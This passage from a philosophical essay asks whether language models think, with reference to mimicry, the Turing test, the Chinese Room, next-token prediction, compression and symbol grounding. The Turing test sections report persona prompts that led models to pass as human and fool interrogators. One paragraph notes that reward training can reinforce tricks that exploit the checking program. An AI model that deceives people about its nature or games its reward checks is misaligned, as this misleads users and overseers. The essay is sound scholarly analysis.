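The first premise is just as plausible if we replace "is conscious" with "thinks". But on Schwitzgebel and Pober's account, we can still show that a mimic has the hidden property, either with direct evidence for it or by arguing that nothing could have the visible feature without it. That argument looks very difficult to make for consciousness, because nobody knows which texts only a conscious being could write. It is more promising for thinking, since some features of a text seem to depend on someone or something having worked the matter out.

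Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition also applies to individual features, so a piece of writing can be mimicry in some respects and not in others. The tone of Claude's notes may be mimicry, because an audience's reaction to familiar-looking mathematics could explain remarks like "Need pure math". That reaction can't explain why Claude's rule for Knuth's problem worked, since a rule that only looked right would have failed when Stappers checked it. The rule's correctness is therefore not mimicry by this definition, although the process that found the rule could still have been something cruder than thinking.

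### Simulated storms and simulated sums

John Searle said that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us all wet. He thought that simulating mental processes on a computer likewise doesn't produce them. But some simulations do carry out the activity they simulate. If a program simulates a clerk adding 4,817 and 2,695 and arrives at 7,512, it has added the two numbers. A program that simulates a chess player plays chess, and someone who writes a sonnet in imitation of Shakespeare has still written a sonnet.

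A simulated storm is not a storm, because a storm consists of wind and water and the simulation contains neither. An imitation can also fall short because of its history. A forged banknote that matched a genuine one down to the last fibre would still be a forgery, because the central bank did not issue it. Addition requires no particular material or history. A process counts as addition if it gives the right result for the numbers put in and would have done so for other numbers as well.

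Even if thinking is a matter of function, a simulation of thinking does not necessarily think. A simulation is an instance of what it simulates only if it performs the defining function on the right sort of inputs and outputs. A heart's function is to pump blood. A heart made of plastic and metal can do this and keep a patient alive, so the material is not essential, but a heart simulated on a computer pumps no blood. A computer simulating addition does add, because it has numerals to work on, just as a clerk with a pencil does.

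Judging by its products, thinking seems more like adding than like pumping. Knuth could prove a theorem about Claude's rule, just as he could have with a colleague's rule, whereas nobody can water a garden with simulated rain. However, thinking about bananas may require some connection to bananas, and a system that receives only text might be like a heart with no blood to pump. That objection concerns what a model's internal states refer to, and it would apply even to a perfect imitation.

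An imitation can also reproduce how an activity looks without performing its function. An actor who plays a mathematician can cover a blackboard with formulas that someone else wrote out, but an actor who plays a singer live on stage usually has to sing. This is because the audience can hear a wrong note but can't check the formulas from their seats. If a mathematician in the audience could call out a new problem, the first actor would have to solve it or be exposed. This pressure, which better-informed predators also put on a mimic, explains why imitating an activity sometimes amounts to doing it.

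Anyone who concludes from mimicry that language models don't think needs to say what keeps their imitation of thinking from being thinking. Searle held that minds depend on the causal powers of brains, as digestion depends on the chemistry of the stomach. A defender of this view needs to explain which powers matter and why silicon lacks them. Ruth Millikan and several other philosophers hold that a state gets its content from the history of selection that gave it its function. The best-known consequence, which Schwitzgebel and Pober mention, is that an exact duplicate of Donald Davidson produced by chance in a swamp would have no mind. But training is itself a kind of selection, so this view doesn't obviously exclude language models. A third option is to say that thinking requires experience. Finally, a critic can accept that thinking is a matter of function but argue that models don't perform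 that function and only produce the kind of text that would result if they did.

The inflationist must also defend two claims. The first is that thinking is like adding. The second is that a model does what thinkers do, across enough unfamiliar cases and, on some accounts, by the right kind of internal steps. The slogan "simulated thinking is thinking" does not establish the second claim, since a model might imitate only the writing without simulating the thinking behind it.

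### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing's test is an attempt to make the audience demanding enough. His 1950 paper begins with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in the original game. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted pass mark, fooling 30 per cent of interrogators after five minutes, takes its figures from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

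Turing also anticipated the complaint that machines merely parrot. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points to a passage where Turing compares a version of the game with only one player and the interrogator to an oral examination. Turing wrote that examiners use these to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". A student who has memorised an answer can get through the first question but will probably fail by the third follow-up.

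Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran a controlled version of the game in which an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, then chose the one they believed to be human. In total, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online played 1,023 games. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine, so a machine indistinguishable from a person would win about 50 per cent. As a check on the interrogators, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s program that rearranges its user's sentences. Some of the language models received a persona prompt, an instruction to behave like a particular sort of person. A further 205 people played a 15-minute version.

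| Machine | Persona prompt | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. Tripling the time did not help them recognise Llama. Their results against ELIZA show that they weren't simply guessing.

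It is less clear whether these results are evidence about thinking. The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human*, the prompt also told the model to type in lower case, misspell words, be bad at maths and not try too hard. The prompt about doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing its weights, so its capacity for thought presumably stayed the same. The lowest scores are an equal problem for using the test to measure thought. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which can't add two numbers, and some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

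Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, since a model has to seem more human than the people it competes with. But interrogators seldom tested the abilities Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they mentioned linguistic style most often. A model instructed to match people's expectations of a human could beat a person who has no such instructions, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players might have done as well with the same instructions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. He adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

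A study in Finland gives some reason to doubt the last remark. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that their human players received and had it write its own role prompt. The games had no time limit and were in Finnish, which is much rarer than English in training data. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. But the sample is small, and by the usual statistical standard the results are compatible with judges who are right nearly two-thirds of the time in the long run.

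Segersven and Henttonen argue that people who dismiss fluent conversation as surface mimicry underrate how much competence it requires. People usually acquire this competence by living in a community, and a study of Finnish society had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had difficulty passing as majority Finns. That is a fair point about social knowledge, but a language model's competence may also be uneven. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear. The game is also an exercise in mimicry by Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition, because a player succeeds entirely through its effect on an audience. An oral examination tests reasoning much more. Rapaport, following Daniel Dennett, likewise distinguishes friendly conversation from aggressive probing. He concludes that what intelligence really is matters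 less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. That may be right for the social effects of chatbots, but people can take a system to be intelligent and be mistaken about how it works.

### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect performance would not guarantee intelligence. He imagined a team of programmers who list every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store the list in a machine. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would pass any test that fits into an hour, but the machine would only look up replies, and all the intelligence in them would be the programmers'. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

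The list would be very long. Suppose that a conversation runs to 500 tokens, which is only a page or so, and that the vocabulary contains 30,000 tokens. The first token can be any of 30,000, and so can the second, so the number of possible sequences is

30,000^500 ≈ 10^2238

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of the sequences are gibberish, and Block's programmers would leave them out. But even if only two tokens were sensible at each point, there would still be 2^500 conversations, or about 10^150, so no physical system could hold a conversation this way.

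Block could accept all this, because his argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If it is, producing the right outputs is not the same as thinking, and a purely behavioural definition of thinking is wrong. But behaviour can still be good evidence of thinking. Schwitzgebel and Pober observe that a machine like Block's could never evolve, since the obvious way to act reliably as if you have a long-term memory is to have one. Llama-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10^11 weights, so it can't store a reply for every possible conversation, and must produce its replies by some process that exploits regularities in language or in the world. This doesn't show that the process is thinking, because the model could use many other methods, such as stitching together memorised fragments or relying on rules of thumb that work in most cases. To find out which method a model uses, researchers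 have to look inside it or find cases in which the methods would give different answers.

### The Chinese Room

Searle's 1980 thought experiment concerns a machine that computes its replies. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a huge rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man compares the characters with those in the book, follows its instructions and passes other characters out, without learning what any of them mean. To the people outside, the replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that the man runs a program for understanding Chinese just as a computer would, yet understands no Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

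The most common response is the systems reply. Its proponents agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, because he is only one part of the machinery, like the processor in a computer. They argue that the whole system, including the rulebook and the paper he uses to keep track of the conversation, understands Chinese.

Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rulebook, does all the working in his head and leaves the room. The man is then the whole system, and he still doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand either, since it contains nothing that isn't in him.

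This answer assumes that the man must understand whatever goes on inside him. Searle's critics deny this. When the man follows the rules, his brain might support a second set of mental states, with its own knowledge and responses, that he can't access. If someone asks him in Chinese about his favourite food, the answer may be dumplings, while in English he says steak. Asking the English speaker couldn't settle what the Chinese speaker understands. Searle found the idea of a second mind absurd and thought that only someone in the grip of a theory would believe it. But his case against it rests mainly on the man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese, and the man would report the same thing if a second mind did understand it.

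The picture of a man with a book also makes the work seem much simpler than it is. Suppose he carried out the calculations of Llama-3.1-405B by hand. Each token takes about one multiplication and one addition for every weight, or about 810 billion operations. At one operation a second, without sleep, he would need more than 25,000 years for a single token. This doesn't affect Searle's logic, since a slow process might lack understanding just as a fast one might. But it does affect how far we should trust our intuition that nothing in the room understands, because we can't picture such a process and imagine a man leafing through a book instead.

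Searle's argument is meant to show that the room doesn't understand what its symbols mean, so it needs a further step to show that the room doesn't think. On some accounts, a system without that understanding could still think in some sense, for example about the symbols themselves, much as someone can solve a logic puzzle about "blickets" without knowing what a blicket is. The thought experiment does show that the man's own understanding is a poor guide to whether there is a thinker in the room, since that thinker would not be him.

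### Who thinks when a model plays a part

Chatbots raise a similar question about who the thinker would be. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) offers an influential answer, which is to describe a chatbot as playing a character. We can then apply everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" to the character without assuming that the underlying system is much like a human being.

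They add that the system is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor with a script. At any moment, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and the model's probabilities are spread over all of them rather than fixed on one from the start. Each new line rules some of them out. The paper calls this a superposition of simulacra, or simulated characters. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to think of an animal for the user to guess. Unless the chatbot has written the animal down in hidden notes, it may not have settled on one. If it has said only that the animal is bigger than a dog, it might reveal a horse on one run and a whale on another.

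If a clever character appears in a conversation, the thinker could be the character, the network, or neither. In fiction, an author often doesn't need to be as clever as a character. Arthur Conan Doyle did not have to be as good a detective as Sherlock Holmes, because he could decide who had committed the crime and then plant the clues. But suppose a novelist has a character solve a difficult chess problem and prints the position and the moves, so that readers can check the solution. If it is right, either the novelist solved the problem or borrowed the solution from someone who did.

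Claude's rule for Knuth's problem is like the chess solution, since anyone could check it and Knuth knew of no earlier solution that Claude could have borrowed. So the working out, whatever we call it, took place somewhere in the system that produced the text. The character did not do it separately, just as Holmes did not help Conan Doyle with the plot. If there was a thinker, it was most plausibly the whole running system rather than the network alone, as the systems reply would lead us to expect. In a single pass the network only assigns probabilities to the next token, and Claude's progress over the hour depended on its notes and the printed results of its programs.

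An author can give a character beliefs and desires that the author doesn't share. Conan Doyle believed in fairies, but his character Holmes refused to take ghosts seriously. An author can't, however, give a character a correct solution that nobody has found. Similarly, a network can play an astronomer in one conversation and a flat-earther in the next, and it would be strange to say that it believed both. We can therefore say that the system worked out an answer and still doubt that it holds the opinions it expresses.

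The comparison with authors has a limit. Conan Doyle had views of his own when he wasn't writing, which is why we can say he only pretended to be Watson. It is unclear whether a language model has any views apart from those of its characters. If it has none, the objection that it is only playing a role is weaker than it sounds, because pretending to believe something normally requires believing something else.

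Authors can also write characters who are less clever than themselves. GPT-4.5 did best in Jones and Bergen's games when it played someone who couldn't spell and was bad at maths. A character's mistakes are therefore poor evidence of what the system behind it can do. A correct solution to a new problem is better evidence, because the system must have some way of producing it.

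## The argument that a model only predicts the next word

Many people would say that we already know how a language model produces a correct solution: it predicts the next token, over and over, and does nothing else. Gary Marcus has called large language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids", in one of several such remarks that Cappelen and Dever (2025) collect in *Going Whole Hog*. Shanahan put the point more carefully when he wrote that a bare model doesn't really know anything "because all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Applied to thinking, the argument runs:

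1. All that a language model does is predict the next token.
2. A system that does nothing but predict the next token does not think.

Therefore language models do not think.

Engineering facts support the first premise, since the network learned by predicting and its output is a list of probabilities. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which implies that a system cannot be thinking if it can be completely described as a predictor. People who use the argument rarely defend this premise, and often rely on the word "just" instead. As Cappelen and Dever point out, nobody would infer from "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" that he is just a basketball player.

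The first premise is also ambiguous. It may mean that the network outputs only predictions. The second premise is then doubtful, because a weather forecaster may publish only predictions and still think hard about each one. Or the first premise may mean that nothing that happens inside the network could count as thinking. The second premise is then no longer doubtful, but the first assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

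### Do the explanations compete?

Grzankowski and colleagues divide arguments of this sort into two kinds. Superfluity arguments are meant to support the no-evidence claim by showing that we can explain a model's output without supposing that it has thoughts. Exclusion arguments are meant to show that the model can't have the mental state in question because it lacks something necessary, such as a history of communicating with other speakers. Either kind can be based on the model's training or its mechanism. For example, someone makes a superfluity argument from training if they say that a model seems to assert things only because it learned from text full of assertions, and one from mechanism if they say that the apparent assertion is nothing but matrix multiplication.

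A superfluity argument has to meet two conditions. First, the explanation without thoughts must compete with the one that includes them, meaning that we can't accept both. Second, it must be the better explanation. Suppose a student hands in a correct proof. "She copied it from a friend" competes with "she worked it out", but "her hand moved the pen" does not.

Explaining a model's output by matrix multiplication seems more like the case of the moving hand than that of the helpful friend. Most people accept that we can explain what someone does both by her beliefs and by the activity of her nerve cells. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore ask deflationists either to accept that the same reasoning would rule out human thoughts or to explain why the two explanations conflict only in machines. Some philosophers do think they conflict in people, because if every bodily movement has a complete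 physical cause, desires seem to play no part in causing it. Jerry Fodor replied that if his wanting something is never literally responsible for his reaching for it, "it's the end of the world". Whoever is right, the problem applies equally to people and machines, so it can't show that only machines lack thoughts.

Grzankowski and colleagues observe that next-token prediction on a broad range of text is a very general task that includes many others. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is a problem in arithmetic, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a problem in logic. A network could learn to reason because reasoning helps it predict tokens like these. This weakens the argument from training, which seems stronger at first because "it learned this from human text" sounds like "she copied it".

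Shanahan uses almost the same sentence about Socrates to argue the opposite. As in his Neil Armstrong example, he thinks we are only asking the model which words are likely to come next. But a system might answer that question by deducing the conclusion or by repeating one that appeared many times in its training text. Repetition is quite likely for the Socrates sentence, but less likely for Shanahan's own example of a valid inference, in which all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle. He accepts that models solve some reasoning problems they haven't seen before, and credits this to a fairly general ability to complete patterns. It isn't obvious how completing that pattern differs from applying a rule of logic, since neither depends on what a squirgle is.

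Gottlieb and colleagues give a different reason for caution, which is that a capacity can involve inference even though its owner does not infer anything. For you to see a chair, your visual system has to work out its distance and shape from ambiguous signals, but you don't perform those inferences yourself. Similarly, some part of a network might carry out inferences without the model as a whole doing so. This is a reasonable objection to concluding that a model thinks just because its task requires reasoning. But it doesn't support the claim that the model only predicts, because it allows that reasoning may be going on somewhere in the system.

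### Is prediction the better explanation?

Even if the two explanations compete, the deflationist still has to show that prediction is the better one. The usual argument is that it is simpler, because it assumes fewer things than an explanation that includes thoughts. But simplicity decides between explanations only when they are equally good in other ways, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that prediction explains too little. Their example is the Sally-Anne task, a test of whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. If a model says "in the basket" because it can keep track of what people believe, it should also cope with quite different stories about mistaken people. Saying that the model predicts the next token gives us no reason to expect this, because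 that description would fit any answer, right or wrong.

A deflationist could reply that next-token prediction does lead us to expect the model to fail if we change the details of the story. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this expectation comes from a further hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns, which a next-token predictor may or may not do. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which studies model behaviour and takes no position on whether models have genuine cognition, defends its results in a similar way. Knowing that models predict tokens, it argues, does not tell us in advance why the pattern it found depends on how the researchers elicited the answers, or why three models with different training diverge.

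*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why the first knows about pitchers of the 1970s but not about whisking eggs. A deflationist can explain the difference by what each model was trained on. The example therefore shows that prediction is an incomplete explanation, but the missing part need not be mental. The serious rival to the view that the model thinks is the more specific claim that it relies on superficial patterns, and experiments can test that claim.

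### The redescription fallacy and the comparison with neurons

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the step from "pretraining minimises prediction error" to "models only predict tokens, so they can't reason". They say this step ignores the later training that gives models new functions, and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) introduced the term and applies it to any argument that a system can't have some capacity because we can describe its operations in simpler terms. The same reasoning would imply that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings.

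The argument that a model can't think because it only predicts the next word can be valid if it comes with evidence that a next-word predictor can't think. For instance, we can conclude from a piano's hammers and strings that it can't make a held note grow louder, because a struck string only fades. A similar argument about next-word prediction has to identify a step in thinking that a predictor can't perform.

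In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro applies this argument to the brain. At the level of basic operations, a brain only passes electrochemical signals, and no single neuron reasons. If predicting tokens showed that models don't reason, then passing signals would show that brains don't reason either. That conclusion is absurd, so the inference must be flawed.

Cappelen and Dever consider a stronger version of the sceptic's argument, which adds that prediction fully explains everything a model does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions and changing one's mind, the sceptic has admitted that models do these things, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. This is a little unfair, since a sceptic could describe the facts neutrally, as strings of tokens that follow other strings, and claim only to explain those. But the argument would still fail, because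 we could describe a conversation between two people just as neutrally, as sounds and movements. A complete account of their nerves and muscles would then explain all of it, but it wouldn't follow that they hadn't been thinking.

A deflationist's best answer is that we have independent grounds for believing that neurons produce thought. Each of us knows from our own case that we think, and strokes and anaesthetics show that our thinking depends on our brains. So describing the brain as a mass of firing cells gives us no reason to doubt that it thinks. We have no such grounds for believing that token prediction produces thought, because whether it can ever amount to thinking is what's in dispute. Shanahan makes a similar point about beliefs. We expect people who believe something to behave in certain ways, based on a mutual understanding that comes from our common evolutionary heritage. He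 writes that those grounds are absent when we deal with a language model.

This answer is right that the comparison gives us no reason to believe that models think. But the comparison was only meant to show that a humble description doesn't rule out thought, and it does. The deflationist has moved from "prediction excludes thinking" to "prediction gives us no reason to expect thinking". Someone who takes the second position has to consider any other reasons to expect it, including what models can do and how they do it. Shanahan himself says that we could fully trust a bare model's arguments if we took it apart and found a mechanism that followed the logic of the problem.

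Gilestro proposes a thought experiment to test how much a model's origin influences our judgment of it. He imagines that we had recovered the same model from an extraterrestrial probe and knew nothing about how it was made. He expects that many readers would think it more likely to be intelligent than the model we actually have. He accepts that origin is evidence, but asks how much it should still count once we know a great deal about a system's behaviour and inner workings. The thought experiment is not entirely clear, because we would still speculate about the model's origin. If it wrote English, we would suspect that it had learned from us, and if it wrote an alien language, we would wonder whether it had learned from its makers' books.

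### Objective and mechanism

A training objective defines what counts as doing well, and a mechanism is how the trained system does it. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, compares the two with evolution and the animals it produces. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. That criterion doesn't specify eyes or wings, but seeing and flying help animals leave descendants, so evolution produced animals that see and fly. Even if we describe a swallow as only maximising its reproductive success, it catches flies by seeing and flying, not by calculating how many descendants it will have.

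Similarly, the loss doesn't determine how a network arrives at its probabilities. Chalmers's example is text about the New York subway. A network that had something like a map of the lines could predict such text better than one that had learned only which station names tend to occur together. If training produces such a map, the network will use it to predict words, but that doesn't mean the network only has information about words.

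The comparison shows that training on prediction could produce thinking, but not that it has. Evolution also produces simple tricks when they work well enough. Frogs will snap at almost any small dark thing that moves, which works well in a pond full of insects. Training might similarly produce a network that uses rough rules that usually favour the right word. Chalmers treats what current models contain as an empirical question, and he notes that their picture of the world often seems fragile.

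The training objective can also affect the mechanism a network learns. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) attributes certain failures to next-token prediction rather than to the transformer design, and distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. One is generating text a token at a time. The other is teacher forcing, a way of training in which the network always sees the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next. For example, a network trained this way to write out routes through a maze always sees the correct first turn when it predicts the second, so it can do well on most of the route by following the corridor. It may never learn to look ahead and choose the first turn, which is the only hard part. Critics who point to next-token training may therefore be right about a particular weakness, but they found it by asking what the training would lead a network to learn,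 which is a much better question than whether the result is "just" prediction.

### The argument from compression

A model can't be predicting the next word by looking it up in a stored copy of its training text, because the text is too large to fit in its weights. Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, has about 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Gilestro conservatively estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, or about 30 to 100 times as much. The true ratio is probably higher, since Meta reports about 15 trillion tokens of training data, which would take up 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token. The weights provide only about 0.07 bits for each of those tokens, less than the one bit needed to record a coin toss, so the model must have compressed the text.

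Prediction and compression are closely related. A predictor can be used to encode a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave that token. At a probability of 0.5, "stove" takes 1 bit, and at 0.05, "kettle" takes about 4.3. Training that lowers the loss therefore also shortens the code for the text. The shortest way to cover many cases is often a general method. A table with the sum of every pair of four-digit numbers would need 81 million entries, but the instructions for adding column by column fit on one page. A network with limited capacity can therefore predict better by learning something like the instructions.

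Gilestro notes that this argument rules out a model that has stored everything, but not one that has stored particular passages, rare facts or test questions. In principle, 140 gigabytes can hold the plain text of more than 100,000 books. Compression also doesn't require thought. Nobody believes that the file compressor gzip understands a document, yet it shortens one by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones.

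Small size is not impressive in itself either. A table of how often each letter follows each other letter could summarise the same terabytes on a sheet of paper, but text generated from it would be gibberish. We need to explain how a model much smaller than its training text can deal sensibly with questions that weren't in it. Deflationists can accept this too. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) grants that models do more than search through stored conversations, as Block's imaginary machine does, but still denies that they have communicative intentions. The compression argument refutes the crudest version of the mimicry objection but leaves open what sort of general method a model has learned.

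### What changes when training rewards correct answers

All this concerns networks that learned to match human text. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards has a different objective. Let x be a problem and y one of the model's possible attempts at it, and let R(y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then tries to increase

the sum, over all possible attempts y, of P(y | x) × R(y),

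which is simply the probability that the model gets the problem right. Human text doesn't appear in this formula. (Some developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained network, which brings it back indirectly.)

This weakens the superfluity argument from training, according to which a model writes what it does because people have written similar things. That may still be why the model first produced a line of working. But if the line had kept leading to wrong answers, training would have made it less probable, however human it sounded. So part of the reason the model writes it now is that it helps to solve problems.

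Shanahan argued that training on human ratings changes little, because the result is still a model of human text whose distribution raters have slightly skewed. It is as if the model had learned from a collection that included extra texts the raters liked. We could describe reward for correct answers in the same way, but the extra texts would be the model's own successful attempts, which no person needs to have written. The model would then be predicting something closer to the words likely to come next in a successful solution, and to do this reliably for new problems, it needs some way of solving them.

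Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue more generally that a thing can gain a new function when its makers rework it for a new purpose. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers developed it as one. People also use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers apparently never reworked it for that purpose, so they count it as only a water displacer. Language models resemble Play-Doh, because developers retrain them to answer questions and give advice. They discuss training on human ratings, and their argument seems even stronger for training that rewards correct answers. But a new function needn't be a mental one, since even a pocket calculator has the function of giving correct sums.

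Training on reward doesn't affect the superfluity argument from mechanism, because the network still multiplies matrices and outputs probabilities. Reward, like the loss, doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so it reinforces a lucky guess or a trick that exploits the checking program just as it reinforces sound reasoning. This kind of reward also applies only where a program can check the answer. When a model discusses grief or describes its own inner life, imitation and human ratings probably explain much more of what it writes.

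### A model's reports about itself

The superfluity argument works best for those descriptions of an inner life. When Blake Lemoine asked LaMDA whether it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, it replied that it wanted everyone to understand that it was "in fact, a person". Reed Berkowitz then asked GPT-3, another language model, the same question with "not sentient" in place of "sentient". On different runs, GPT-3 replied that it wasn't sentient, that it didn't want to be, or that it was sentient. Chalmers, who describes both exchanges, concludes that such fragile reports aren't compelling evidence. He adds that, as with reports of pain, LaMDA could have learned to make such claims from its training text.

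A model's statements that it is thinking, such as "I've thought about this carefully", are as easy to imitate as the remarks in Claude's notes, so a model that only mimics thinking is about as likely to produce them as one that thinks. Denials are no better as evidence, since developers can train a model to deny having a mind as easily as to claim one.

Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed a test for machine consciousness that tries to avoid the difficulty. If a system described the features of consciousness convincingly without having learned anything from human talk about it, that would be some evidence that the system was conscious. Chalmers suggests building a language model whose training data excludes such talk. Its developers would have to leave out far more than philosophy and psychology, because novels, letters and ordinary conversations are full of people describing what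 they think and feel.

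## Whether a model's internal states are about anything

Readers take the text that language models write to be about things such as bananas, chess and the New York subway. A thought is always about something, which philosophers call its content. If nothing inside a model has content, its internal states can at most resemble thoughts, as a crack in a wall can resemble a river on a map.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad called the difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese can follow each word to other words, but never to the things they stand for. As Millière and Buckner explain, a model trained only on text seems to be in the same position. It has a great deal of information about which words go together, but it isn't clear what grounds them, that is, what connects a word like "banana" to actual bananas.

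### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that training on form alone gives a system "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as marks on a page, bytes or the movements of a speaker's mouth, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, in particular the speaker's communicative intent (what the speaker wants to get across). On their account, understanding an expression means working out that intent. Bender (2024) gives the same definitions in lecture slides.

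Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is a story about two people who live on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing. Then the islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, but it has learned how people respond to exciting news, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!" Bender and Koller think she might well accept this, because she supplies the meaning herself. They expect the octopus to fail when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks.

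The story is persuasive partly because the octopus has only overheard two people chatting. A current model has learned from many texts about bears and how people have fought them off. Bender and Koller could reply that these texts are only more form, but they also predicted that a system trained on form alone would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Each test that such a system passes makes that prediction harder to defend, unless we call a test sufficiently sensitive only when models fail it.

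*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al., 2021) applies the point about intent to text that models generate. It argues that a model has no communicative intent and that its text isn't based on the real world or a model of the world, so any meaning readers find in the text is meaning they have put there themselves. *Do Language Models Communicate?* objects that this view of communication is too restrictive. The argument also doesn't settle whether models think. A lack of intent might show that a model isn't communicating, but its internal states could still be about something. A cat waiting at a mousehole, for example, presumably has the mouse in mind, though it doesn't intend to communicate anything.

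### Floridi's argument

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as "agency without intelligence". Gilestro reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. Intelligence requires the processing of mental content or meanings.
2. Language models work on the formal structure of texts, not on their meaning.

Therefore language models lack intelligence.

On this view, people who find understanding in a model's text are like people who see faces in clouds. Gilestro objects that once we accept both premises, nothing a model does could count against the conclusion, though that is true of any valid argument. More seriously, he argues that the second premise can't be tested, because Floridi never specifies what would show that a model was processing meanings. Correct answers count as sophisticated statistics, and written-out reasoning counts as simulated reasoning. According to Gilestro, Floridi in 2023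 cited models' failures at simple mathematics and the Turing test, and kept his verdict after models had largely overcome several such weaknesses.

The second premise can also mean two things. The weaker reading is that each step in a network depends only on numbers, whatever they stand for. That is true, but each step in a formal proof depends only on the form of the previous lines, and the proof can still be about triangles. Floridi needs the stronger reading, that a model's states have no meaning at all, which doesn't follow from the weaker one. Gilestro would withdraw his charge if someone supplied a criterion that a finding about a model's behaviour or mechanism could meet or fail to meet. Theories of content are the obvious place to look for one.

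### Theories of content

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) goes through the main theories of representation and argues that language models meet several of the conditions those theories set.

Informational theories start from the way smoke carries information about fire. For Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true if the state, together with suitable background conditions, gives it a probability of 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make it more likely. A network state that occurs when the input is about cats can meet the weaker condition, because encounters with cats lead people to write about them. Some causal theories seem harder to satisfy, since no cat has acted on the network directly. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a long causal chain still counts as a causal connection. They add that a barometer represents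 a coming storm without causing it or being caused by it, since a drop in air pressure produces both the reading and the storm.

These conditions may be too easy to meet, because a printed page about cats also carries information about them. Most theories therefore add that the system must use the information, which researchers test by altering a network's states and watching its output. It is also unclear whether a state is about cats or, as Stoljar and Zhang would say, about the word "cat". When you see a cat, your visual state carries information about the light on your retinas as well as about the cat, but we still say you are seeing the cat. One reason is that very different patterns of light can produce the same state, and the cat is what they have in common. Goldstein and Levinstein report that in one Claude model, the same internal features respond to a concept in English, French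 and Chinese. This suggests that the features aren't about a particular word, though a sceptic could say they are about a group of words that translate one another.

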